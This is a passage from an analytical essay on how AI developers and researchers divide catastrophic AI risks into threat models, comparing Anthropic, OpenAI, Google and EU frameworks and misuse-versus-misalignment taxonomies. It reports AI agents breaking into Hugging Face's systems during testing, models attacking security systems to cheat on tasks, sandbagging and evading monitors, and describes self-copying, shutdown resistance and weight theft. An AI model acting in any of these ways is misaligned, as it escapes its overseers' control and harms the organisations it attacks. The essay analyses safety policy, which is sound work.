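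These arguments justify drafting many scenarios, but not keeping them all. Drafting a scenario takes much less work than modelling it fully, which may require hundreds of expert estimates. After choosing its safeguards, a developer could ask outsiders to invent new scenarios, then fully model only those that defeat a safeguard. Scenarios written to persuade need more caution, because people tend to think a danger is more likely once someone has described it in detail.

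### When nobody knows the probabilities

A more basic objection to a floor on probability is that nobody can estimate the probability of a theft. Lempert (2019) argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, in a fast-changing world. Robust decision making is a set of methods for what Lempert calls "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them.

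The analyst begins with a proposed plan instead of a forecast, and uses a computer model to calculate how the plan would perform under a very large number of assumptions. The analyst then looks for conditions in which the plan fails, changes it to deal with them, and tests it again. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast this with using models to describe a single best-estimate future. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) describe how seven American states used the approach to find ways of making the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable.

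The search for failures is called scenario discovery. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, explain that a scenario in this method is a set of future states of the world in which a policy fails to meet its goals. The analysis therefore determines the boundaries between scenarios, whereas most AI risk analysts choose theirs at the start.

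In the weapons example, suppose the developer plans to improve its filters and wants the remaining loss to be at most 80. The computer tries thousands of evenly spread combinations of the probability of theft, from 0 to 50%, and the loss after a theft, from 100 to 500. The plan fails in about 58% of them. A statistical search then looks for a short description of the failures, such as "theft is more than 20% likely and causes a loss above 250".

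Bryant and Lempert judge such a description by its coverage (the share of all failures it includes) and its density (the share of the cases it includes that are failures). This one has a coverage of about 65% and a density of nearly 100%. Relaxing it to "more than 10% likely and a loss above 200" raises the coverage to about 91% but lowers the density to about 88%. The analyst has to decide whether it is worse to miss failures or to raise false alarms.

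Removing dangerous material from the training data fails in about 44% of the same combinations, so by this measure it is the more robust plan. But these percentages depend on the ranges the analyst chose and are not probabilities. If the analyst had tested only theft probabilities below 10%, filters would have looked much better.

Somebody still has to judge how likely theft is, but a rough estimate can be enough. If a theft would cause a loss of 300, filters meet the goal as long as the probability of theft is below about 16%. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above or below 16%.

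Scenario discovery can only search the possibilities that somebody has put into the model. If the developer's model had no variable for theft, a million runs would not reveal the problem. Water planners also have usable models of rivers and reservoirs, while nobody has a comparable model of how AI leads to catastrophe. For now, AI risk analysts can probably use the method's question more easily than its software. They can ask what would have to be true for a proposed safeguard to fail, and write the threat model around the answer.

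### Coding scenarios instead of splitting them

Another way to keep the list short is to give each scenario several labels. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six risks along seven dimensions and attaches general safety measures to the possible values:

| Dimension | What it records | A measure Chin attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody means to do harm | Customer checks, if so |
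| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Tests of dangerous capabilities, if it succeeds |
| Entity | Whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm | Ways to observe AI agents, if AI does |
| Polarity | Whether one agent is responsible or several interact | Maps of their interactions, if several |
| Linearity | Whether the harm follows a simple chain or involves feedback | Methods for analysing whole systems, if there is feedback |
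| Reach | Whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity | Impact assessments, if it does |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | Evaluation in real-world use, if it follows |

With three values for entity and two for each of the others, the labels distinguish 192 combinations without requiring a separate threat model for each. They also make gaps easier to see. An analyst who notices that every listed scenario has a single responsible agent will probably think to look for one with several.

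But scenarios with the same labels can need different safeguards. Chin gives cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the same labels on all seven dimensions except entity, where they differ because an AI system could in theory carry out a cyberattack alone. However, preparing hospitals for a pandemic doesn't protect a power grid from hackers. Chin therefore also draws a step-by-step pathway for each risk to find the measures specific to it. Chin points out that tiny AI-designed weapons and AI-enabled surveillance share the labels of chemical and biological weapons but come about in very different ways.

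The labels also require judgement, as Chin acknowledges. For a gradual loss of control over AI, Chin describes competency as "variable" in the text but "competent" in the summary table. More seriously, each measure is tied to a single value, but a safeguard may work only for a particular combination of values. For example, checking customers' identities helps against a person who misuses the developer's service, but not against one who has stolen the model.

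Chin's scheme gives the same seven labels to a person who uses a model to build a biological weapon, whether that person pays for the service or steals the weights. Chin accepts that other dimensions may be useful, and an obvious one to add is whether the developer still controls the model. An analyst could then group all the scenarios in which the developer has lost control and rank the interventions for that group separately.

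## How do AI companies decide which risks get their own category?

In its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve AI companies that had published policies on severe risks. The policies all rely on thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. A company has to decide which abilities to watch separately before it sets thresholds.

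Three large developers have made this decision in different ways. Anthropic used four threat models in February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories", for which the company tests its models and prepares safeguards, and five "research categories" that it is still studying. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four risk domains.

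| Danger | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, own framework | OpenAI, legal framework | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and novel biological or chemical weapons | Two threat models | One category, two levels | One category, two tiers | One domain |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Outside the four | Research category | Same category as biological weapons | Same domain as biological weapons |
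| Cyberattacks | Outside the four | Tracked category | Category | Domain |
| Manipulation of the public | Outside the four | None | Category | Domain |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Part of a threat model on automated research | Tracked category | Part of "loss of control" | Same domain as misalignment |
| AI that acts against its developer's wishes | Threat model (sabotage) | Research categories | Part of "loss of control" | Same domain as AI research |

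The companies build similar products, and Anthropic and OpenAI both draw on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. So differences in what the companies know about the dangers probably explain little of why their risk categories differ.

### The published criteria

Anthropic prefers to study a few risks thoroughly rather than many superficially. It prioritizes threat models where potential damage and likelihood are both high and AI clearly adds to the danger. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless AI seems likely to change that. It then considers whether work on one threat model would help with others, and whether there would be early warning.

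OpenAI tracks an ability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: somebody can trace a causal route from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can show how close a model is to posing the risk;
- severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: the same people could not have done this, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021;
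- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Both companies' criteria help to decide which risks deserve attention, but not whether two risks belong in separate categories. Neither company asks whether two risks need different safeguards. Anthropic's interest in work that helps with several threat models even favours risks that share safeguards. That is a good reason to work on those risks, but it doesn't justify separating them. OpenAI's fifth criterion comes closest to the tests in the previous section, because irreversible harm calls for an earlier response.

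The criteria do explain some of the table. Anthropic used to analyse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It now concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more, while somebody who wants a nuclear weapon mainly lacks the materials. This fits the tests well, since guarding materials prevents more harm than filtering a chatbot's answers when materials are the obstacle. OpenAI's legal framework puts all four kinds of weapon under one heading, but the company mostly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats.

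Companies' decisions about cyberattacks are harder to explain. Anthropic studies cyberattacks elsewhere in the company but left them out of its four threat models in February. One likely reason is that it considers biological and chemical weapons much harder to defend against than cyberattacks. OpenAI gave cyberattacks their own category because a model that automates them could greatly increase their number. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating for the first time, based on the model's hacking abilities.

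The "measurable" criterion also has a drawback, because a danger that nobody can measure may need its own threat model more than one with good tests. Somebody has to work out what evidence would reveal it. OpenAI partly addresses this through its research categories, some of which have their own response. For example, if a model deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging), OpenAI would look for a way to get its real performance or assume a cautious upper limit. This is a reasonable use of a pathway, since it adds a safeguard without a full set of scenarios.

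Anthropic's sabotage threat model is unusual because it measures harm by the effect on other risks. It focuses on sabotage that could make another catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If the other threat models account for 100 expected deaths without sabotage, a 50% increase adds 50. The analyst has to leave sabotage out when estimating that 100 to avoid counting the same deaths twice. A separate threat model still seems right, because checks on an AI model's goals and on its work inside a company have little in common with filters that block help with making weapons.

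### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's decision to separate known from novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. The threat model for known weapons covers individuals or small groups with few resources. The one for novel weapons covers better-funded teams, probably with experts, who design something that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

Anthropic gives three reasons for giving novel weapons their own category. These weapons could cause greater harm, everything about them is more uncertain, and the people who would try to make them are probably different and more sophisticated. An analyst could account for the greater harm by raising the severity estimate, and for the greater uncertainty by widening its range. Only the difference in attackers could justify a separate category, and only if it affects which safeguards work best.

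In February, the safeguards for known and novel weapons differed. For known weapons, Anthropic relied on its filters, customer vetting, jailbreak fixes and weight security. For novel weapons, its only listed measure was to keep testing what its models could do. Some of the existing safeguards would hinder work on both kinds of weapon, but the company had not aimed its filters at every use that the novel-weapons threat model covers.

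The arguments for safety were also different. In a trial on known weapons, people who planned for two days with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, scored 63%, while people with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, fairly close to the 2.8 at which Anthropic would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its best models would help an attacker, so it argued that its safeguards were good enough.

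For novel weapons, Anthropic argued that its models weren't capable enough. The evidence was mixed. On a test of creative biology with harmless agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. But experts who used the model for a difficult laboratory plan made an average of 5.6 critical errors, more than the 1.8 Anthropic needed to rule out the ability it was worried about. An argument from inability can fail because the next model is better, whereas an argument from safeguards can fail when somebody finds a lasting jailbreak, so the company has to watch for different things.

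### Is novelty only a matter of severity?

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are the best evidence that novel weapons differ from known ones only in severity. For novel weapons it recommends "similar measures" to those for known weapons, but "to a higher standard". Even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic also says of both kinds of weapon that defences are hard to build and that there may be little warning. If the best safeguards against novel weapons are stronger versions of those for known weapons, a developer could use one threat model with two tiers.

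The main argument for a split is that filters covering every use relevant to novel weapons could block a lot of legitimate research in the life sciences. Anthropic isn't sure that any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would justify this harm to society.

Suppose a developer can choose between filters and identity checks on customers who do advanced biology. The expected loss from each of the two kinds of weapon is 100 (all figures are invented). For both kinds, the filters prevent 60% of the loss and the checks prevent 40%.

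| Weapon | Safeguard | Harm prevented | Value of research lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Filters | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Known | Identity checks | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Novel | Filters | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Novel | Identity checks | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The safeguards are equally effective against both kinds of weapon, but filters block much more research in the novel case, so the better choice changes. An analyst who compared only the harm prevented would miss this.

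The better choice also depends on the size of the loss from novel weapons, *N*, which is what Anthropic knows least about. Filters are worth 0.6*N* − 70 and identity checks 0.4*N* − 10, which are equal when *N* is 300. Above 300, filters are best for both kinds of weapon, so the case for a split disappears.

More capable attackers may weaken some safeguards too. A team with a real laboratory could look like a legitimate customer. Anthropic also removes some dangerous material from its training data, but thinks a sophisticated attacker who has the weights could plausibly undo this by training the model further. In the earlier example, removing such material prevented 50% of the loss after a theft. If skilled thieves reduced that to less than about 32%, filters would become the better choice overall.

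Known and novel weapons should be separate categories for now, according to the tests in the previous section. They require different evidence, and nobody can yet rank the safeguards for novel weapons. The risk from novel weapons also isn't clearly too unlikely to matter. Anthropic thinks the whole sequence of events is highly unlikely, but it rated this risk as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's August report began to estimate the probabilities. Once somebody can also estimate the effects and research costs, the company may be able to combine the two categories again.

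Anthropic covers chemical weapons in the same threat models as biological ones, although it considers them less likely to cause a comparable catastrophe. Attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach that scale, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. That difference in timing is worth noting as a pathway in the shared threat models. But a developer can use much the same filters and access controls against both, so a separate threat model would add little.

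### How a tier can hide a split

OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction between known and novel weapons, but treats them as two levels of one category. It defines "High" abilities as those that significantly increase existing risks, and "Critical" abilities as those that create a "qualitatively new threat vector", a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. If a threat model is an account of how a harm comes about, a new route sounds very much like a new threat model.

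| Level | What the model could do with biological or chemical weapons | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help a person with basic training to make a known weapon | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical | Help an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the whole process without people | Stop development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, and support public policy and pandemic preparedness |

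OpenAI's preferred response changes between High and Critical, even though both levels share a heading. The company protects a finished model at High, but at Critical it does not develop the model further. If Critical were only a more severe version of High, we would expect OpenAI to require stronger filters and security instead. Support for pandemic preparedness also helps if a biological weapon was made with somebody else's model.

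The Critical definition may also cover two separate threats, joined by the word "or". Limiting which laboratory equipment a model can operate could stop it from carrying out the process alone, but would do much less to stop an expert who asks the model for advice and does the laboratory work in person.

A company can safely put these possibilities in one category if it has worked out how to respond to each. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to the Critical level in any of its three categories.

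### The first model to reach the Critical level

The gap became important in the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in.

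OpenAI paused only the model work that failed to meet new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

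OpenAI can fairly argue that the rule worked. The framework required a halt only until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of the work while it strengthened them. But OpenAI was writing the requirements after the danger had appeared and with a major release waiting. It would have had more time if it had treated Critical hacking ability as a separate threat model in 2025 and specified the safeguards then.

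Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they evidently did not cover the internal test. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It now monitors all training and testing in which its stronger models can use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

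The 2025 framework already addressed part of this. Once a model reached High hacking ability, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that no other category triggered such safeguards. But a hacking test isn't obviously "large-scale internal deployment", so a reader could easily have thought the rule didn't apply. Under the broader requirements described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal uses in which the model has tools, and a model must pass an alignment test before internal use.

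OpenAI now lists two ways Astra's hacking ability could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could act without permission. The company tested these separately. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another evaluation gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

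A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. OpenAI gives both pathways the same overall Critical rating, but each has its own safeguards and evidence. This is more informative than Anthropic's single risk rating for eight pathways, because a reader can see which safeguard has improved.

### Does faster AI research belong with loss of control?

In 2025, OpenAI split up its "Model Autonomy" category. It made AI self-improvement a tracked category and moved a model's ability to act alone for long periods and its ability to survive and copy itself to its research categories. OpenAI explained that rapidly accelerating AI progress was a distinct danger that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse, and that it required different tests.

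One sign of Critical self-improvement would be new generations of models arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A perfectly obedient model could cause this. The danger is that new abilities and risks would appear faster than people could assess them. A model that copies itself and resists shutdown is dangerous for a different reason, and its developer would see different evidence.

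OpenAI's requirements differ too. At the High level of self-improvement, the company requires only security controls. It requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model can act alone for long periods and is dangerous in any tracked category. The separation therefore passes the tests fairly easily.

A year later, OpenAI recombined these dangers for legal purposes in a single three-tier scale for loss of control, which covers a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. The scale assumes that all three rise together. If each could be low, medium or high, there would be 27 combinations, but the scale describes only three. For example, it has no obvious place for an honest model that makes research five times faster.

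Astra became better at hiding misbehaviour but apparently less inclined to misbehave, an example of how the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. Yet in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A developer would want to know about both changes, because better monitoring deals with the hiding and better training with the inclination.

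A good argument for grouping the dangers anyway is that all of them can defeat human oversight. Google takes this view of AI research ability, which it thinks could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, says the framework is now in its fourth version since 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, notes that this version merged research ability and misalignment into one domain. The reviewer thinks the framework has improved overall but still depends on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

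Google still treats misalignment and research ability differently in some ways within the merged domain, so the merger is mostly a change of heading. Google can accept a model that reaches its early-warning level for misalignment if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, but it makes no such exception for research ability. It also measures the two differently. For most dangerous abilities, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to draw them out. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can learn about research ability from how much its own work has sped up.

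### Where the safeguards have to be

Google comes closest to stating the criterion this kind of split needs. It puts misuse in one group and AI research and misalignment in another. It requires safeguards such as monitoring for both groups when it releases a model to outsiders, but for high-risk internal use it requires them only for the second group. Google explains that these safeguards differ because the two groups could lead to severe harm through different deployments, whereas protecting the weights generally helps with both.

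But Google lists cyberattacks only under misuse. Suppose one of its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did. The cyber rules would not have required Google to monitor the test, because it had not released the model. Google would have to rely on its misalignment rules, but their early-warning level is about stealth and situational awareness, and a model can break into a computer without being especially good at either.

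OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, instead groups safeguards by stage. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches their behaviour during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. Grouping by stage makes it harder to overlook an internal test, whatever category the danger belongs to. It is less useful for deciding what a test should look for, so a developer probably needs to check its list of dangers against its list of stages.

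### When another company's model has no safeguards

All these categories concern harm from a developer's own models, but an attacker may be able to use another developer's. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add little risk. Anthropic reports both the risk that its models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does.

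Both companies consider attackers' ability to switch to another model when deciding how much harm to attribute to their own, but it can also change which intervention is best. Suppose filters stop 60% of the harm from people who use the developer's service, while better public defences cost the same and stop 20% of the harm whichever model the attacker uses. If a share *x* of attackers can switch to an unprotected model, filters prevent only 60% × (1 − *x*) of the total harm. Public defences are better once more than two-thirds of attackers can switch.

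A government or developer that could fund such defences should analyse the availability of unprotected models separately. A company that can only change its own product can account for that availability when it estimates how much harm its safeguards prevent.

### Categories that the European Union chose

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets four risk categories for companies that sign it: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess each risk, write scenarios for it and define tiers mainly by what a model can do, but they decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them.

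OpenAI uses the same four headings in its legal framework, which serves as its public summary for the Code. The framework sets a much lower severity threshold, covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Lowering the threshold probably gives a company more risks to analyse, but it doesn't help the company decide which risks belong in the same category.

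The Code did lead OpenAI to describe the danger of manipulation, which OpenAI's own framework did not include as a category in 2025. OpenAI may have left it out because influence campaigns are hard to measure before release and do their harm gradually. The legal framework has a category for manipulation, but OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for it and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. By the tests in the previous section, that is a good reason for a separate category, because most of the effort should not go into the usual threshold and pre-release test.

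It also shows that tiers based on ability don't account for differences in safeguards. Two companies with equally capable models would be in the same tier even if one had accidentally switched its filters off for a month. Only a scenario with missing safeguards would reveal the difference, and the Code leaves it to the companies to write one.

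## Does it matter whether a human, an AI system or nobody intends the harm?

Google requires different safeguards for misuse and for misalignment, and many other lists of AI risks are also divided first by who, if anyone, intends the harm. Who intends it matters a good deal for prevention, because a hostile customer and an untrustworthy AI system require different safeguards, but it matters less once an attack is under way. Focusing on intent can also distract analysts from asking whether the people who run the safeguards can be trusted.

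### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually sorted risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out too much. People worried about either kind of risk look for one person whose behaviour needs to change. Someone worried about misuse, such as faked videos or armed drones, will try to keep the technology away from bad actors or deter them from using it. Someone worried about accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, will ask engineers for systems that are easier to understand and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

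Sometimes nobody intends the harm. Some historians think that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped countries find one another's hidden nuclear missiles. A government that didn't want a war might then feel it had to strike first in a crisis. Better engineering and stricter rules for users would do little to reduce this risk. Governments would have to agree on limits.

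Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this the structural perspective, and they wanted analysts to apply it to accidents and misuse as well. For example, when an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but so would regulation or legal liability that deterred them from switching off the brake.

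The crash was both an accident and a structural failure, so the two can't be separate rows in Kaplan and Garrick's list, where categories must not overlap. An analyst who gives accidents a 3% probability and structural failures 2% can't add them to get 5%. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says people could reserve the term "structural risk" for risks where structural causes are especially important, but that the category would have vague boundaries.

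Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the author to mean that much, perhaps most, of the risk of catastrophe comes from negligent but unintended events. Rohin Shah replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To Shah, "structural" does suggest that nobody was in the wrong.

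Whether the developer knew about the danger matters more for choosing an intervention than who, if anyone, intended the harm. A developer who didn't know needs better tests, while one who knew and went ahead needs a reason to stop, such as a large fine.

### Three longer lists

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe. People may use AI maliciously, competition may push companies and countries to be careless, organisations may have accidents, and "rogue" AI systems may escape human control.

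Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted harms to society with a decision tree about accountability. It asks up to five questions about the people who created the AI:

1. Is one group mainly accountable for it?
2. Did the group expect it to have a major impact on society?
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk?
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone?
5. Were they acting for a state?

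The type of harm depends on which of five yes-or-no questions is the first to be answered "no". If all five answers are "yes", the harm belongs to a sixth type. In the first type, nobody in particular is accountable. An example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes.

This tree covers every possible harm, but Critch and Russell point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also do that without being useful. They consider a classification useful only if it helps people identify new risks or helpful interventions. The second condition is close to asking whether a split changes what should be done.

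At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, used four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The four lists compare roughly as follows:

| Who means harm? | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, company or state | Misuse: limits on access, deterrence | Malicious use: biosecurity, restricted access, legal liability | Criminal weaponization: safeguards that are hard to remove. State weaponization: AI-assisted negotiation, shared control | Misuse: security, limits on access, monitoring |
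| An AI system | No separate category | Rogue AIs: research on control, no use in the riskiest settings | No separate category | Misalignment: better oversight and training, then containment |
| Nobody, but one developer is at fault | Accidents: more understandable and robust systems | Organizational risks: safety culture, audits, information security | Bigger than expected: limits on impact. Worse than expected: alignment with users. Willful indifference: audits, industry standards | Mistakes: testing, gradual release |
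| Nobody, and no single developer is at fault | Structure: shared norms and institutions | AI race: regulation, international coordination | Diffusion of responsibility: regulation and oversight of algorithms | Structural risks: usually a different remedy for each |

The biggest disagreement is about AI systems that pursue harmful goals. Critch and Russell consider only what the creators expected and intended. They therefore put a system that deceives its users to avoid being switched off in the same category, "worse than expected", as an email assistant that gradually makes people distrust one another. This may be sensible for a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible, but a laboratory deciding what to test for would need to separate the two cases.

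Researchers also differ on whether it matters who the malicious people are. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments and companies. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people makes terrorism less likely but gives those people more power to abuse, so a single entry for "malicious use" could easily lead to the wrong choice.

Critch and Russell separate criminals from states partly for this reason. Against criminals, they suggest scrambling an AI program's code so that nobody can remove the part that blocks harmful requests, though the methods are still too inefficient to be practical. Scrambling would also stop a state without a strong AI laboratory, but a state that can build its own systems doesn't need to tamper with anyone else's. Critch and Russell therefore suggest AI tools that might help countries negotiate, which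 they admit may have little chance of working.

### Why Google DeepMind's researchers divide risks by their remedies

Shah and colleagues wanted to sort routes to harm into broad groups that similar safeguards can address. They asked "which actor, if any, has bad intent", because defences against bad people differ a lot from defences against bad AI systems. The nuclear engineers reasoned in much the same way when they grouped accidents by what it takes to control them.

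Their definition of misalignment follows from this. An AI system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. "Knowingly" covers any harm whose cause is present in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't put it into words. Rejecting loan applicants because they belong to a minority group is therefore misalignment, but joking about death to a user at a funeral is a mistake if nobody has told the model about the funeral.

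Drawing the line here makes sense because examining the model can reveal misalignment, while preventing a mistake may require information from outside the model. Overseers who could find out everything the model "knew" would discover the bias against minorities but not the funeral. They would also get no warning if a model designed a new chemical with destructive properties that neither it nor anyone else had foreseen.

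The main defence against misuse is to deny bad actors access to dangerous abilities. The developer first tests whether the model has any. If it does, the developer adds safeguards much like those Anthropic uses against known weapons, such as monitoring, customer vetting and security for the model's weights, and testers try to get past them. Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that attackers who do get access can do less damage.

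Vetting users does little about an untrustworthy model, so the first line of defence against misalignment is to train a more trustworthy one. This gets harder as models become more capable, because people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge AI systems. For example, two copies of a model might point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Developers would then look for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those too.

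For the second line of defence, the developer assumes that this training has failed and treats the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does. To check these safeguards, testers train or instruct a model to attempt something harmful and see whether it succeeds.

Misuse and misalignment pass the tests for separate threat models fairly easily, at least for a developer. A central safeguard against each does little against the other, and the developer needs different evidence to detect each one.

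Shah and colleagues left mistakes and structural risks out of their plan partly because of the remedies each requires. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They see two possible exceptions: military systems, which competition may push into use too early, and AI research that produces a dangerous technology by accident. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which one company can't create. That is a fair reason for a company to leave them out, but a government that copied the company's list would miss some of the risks it is best placed to reduce.

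Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help steal its weights. They expect the safeguards against misuse and misalignment to be useful together here, but say researchers should also look for safeguards specific to such combinations.

### Does anyone need to know who is in charge?

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argued that people still mostly use AI systems as tools, but that as the systems become more independent, misusing one will mean telling it to pursue a goal by itself. After that first instruction, its behaviour will look much like that of a system that chose the same goal without being told.

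Ngo finds the same overlap in technical work. Developers need much of the same equipment to monitor their models as to monitor their users. Researchers have to find the inputs that would suddenly change a model's behaviour, whether someone planted a hidden trigger in it or it is pretending to be well behaved until it has an opportunity to misbehave. A hidden message from one AI system that makes another misbehave resembles a jailbreak, except that a human usually writes the jailbreak.

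Ngo suggests using one category instead of two, the "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Ngo says that most of the time we don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

This is a good argument about responding to an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had to get them out and secure its systems, whether or not a person had chosen the target. Reactor crews who follow symptom-based procedures can likewise restore cooling before they know what failed. But many safeguards work at or before the first step, where misuse and misalignment do differ:

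| Intervention | If a person misuses the AI | If the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | Stops thieves | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Catches hostile requests | Catches harmful actions that nobody requested |
| Limits on concentrated power | Leave a small group with fewer means to take control | Leave a rogue system with fewer means to take control |
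| Checks on customers | Keep some bad actors out | Do very little |
| Amplified oversight in training | Does little, unless it also teaches the model to refuse | Makes a misaligned model less likely |

Suppose a developer can adopt only one safeguard (the figures are invented). Monitoring prevents half the harm from misuse and half the harm from misalignment. Customer checks prevent 60% of the harm from misuse and none from misalignment, while amplified oversight prevents 60% of the harm from misalignment and none from misuse. Monitoring is the best choice as long as misuse accounts for between about 17% and 83% of the expected harm. Within that range, an analyst who combines the two dangers, as Ngo proposes, will choose the right safeguard without knowing the exact share.

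If the developer has the resources for a second safeguard, it needs to know how much of the expected harm comes from misuse. Customer checks are the better addition if misuse accounts for more than half, and amplified oversight is better if it accounts for less.

Ngo would instead split AI risks by the size of the actor. Policies on biological weapons often assume that the danger comes from terrorists, which is a reason not to publish a model's weights. But Ngo thinks most of the worst biological weapons probably come from state militaries, which will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes weights. If so, publishing them might help defenders more than attackers. The actor's size also matters for a misaligned AI, which is a very different problem on a single server in the Bahamas than throughout a major military.

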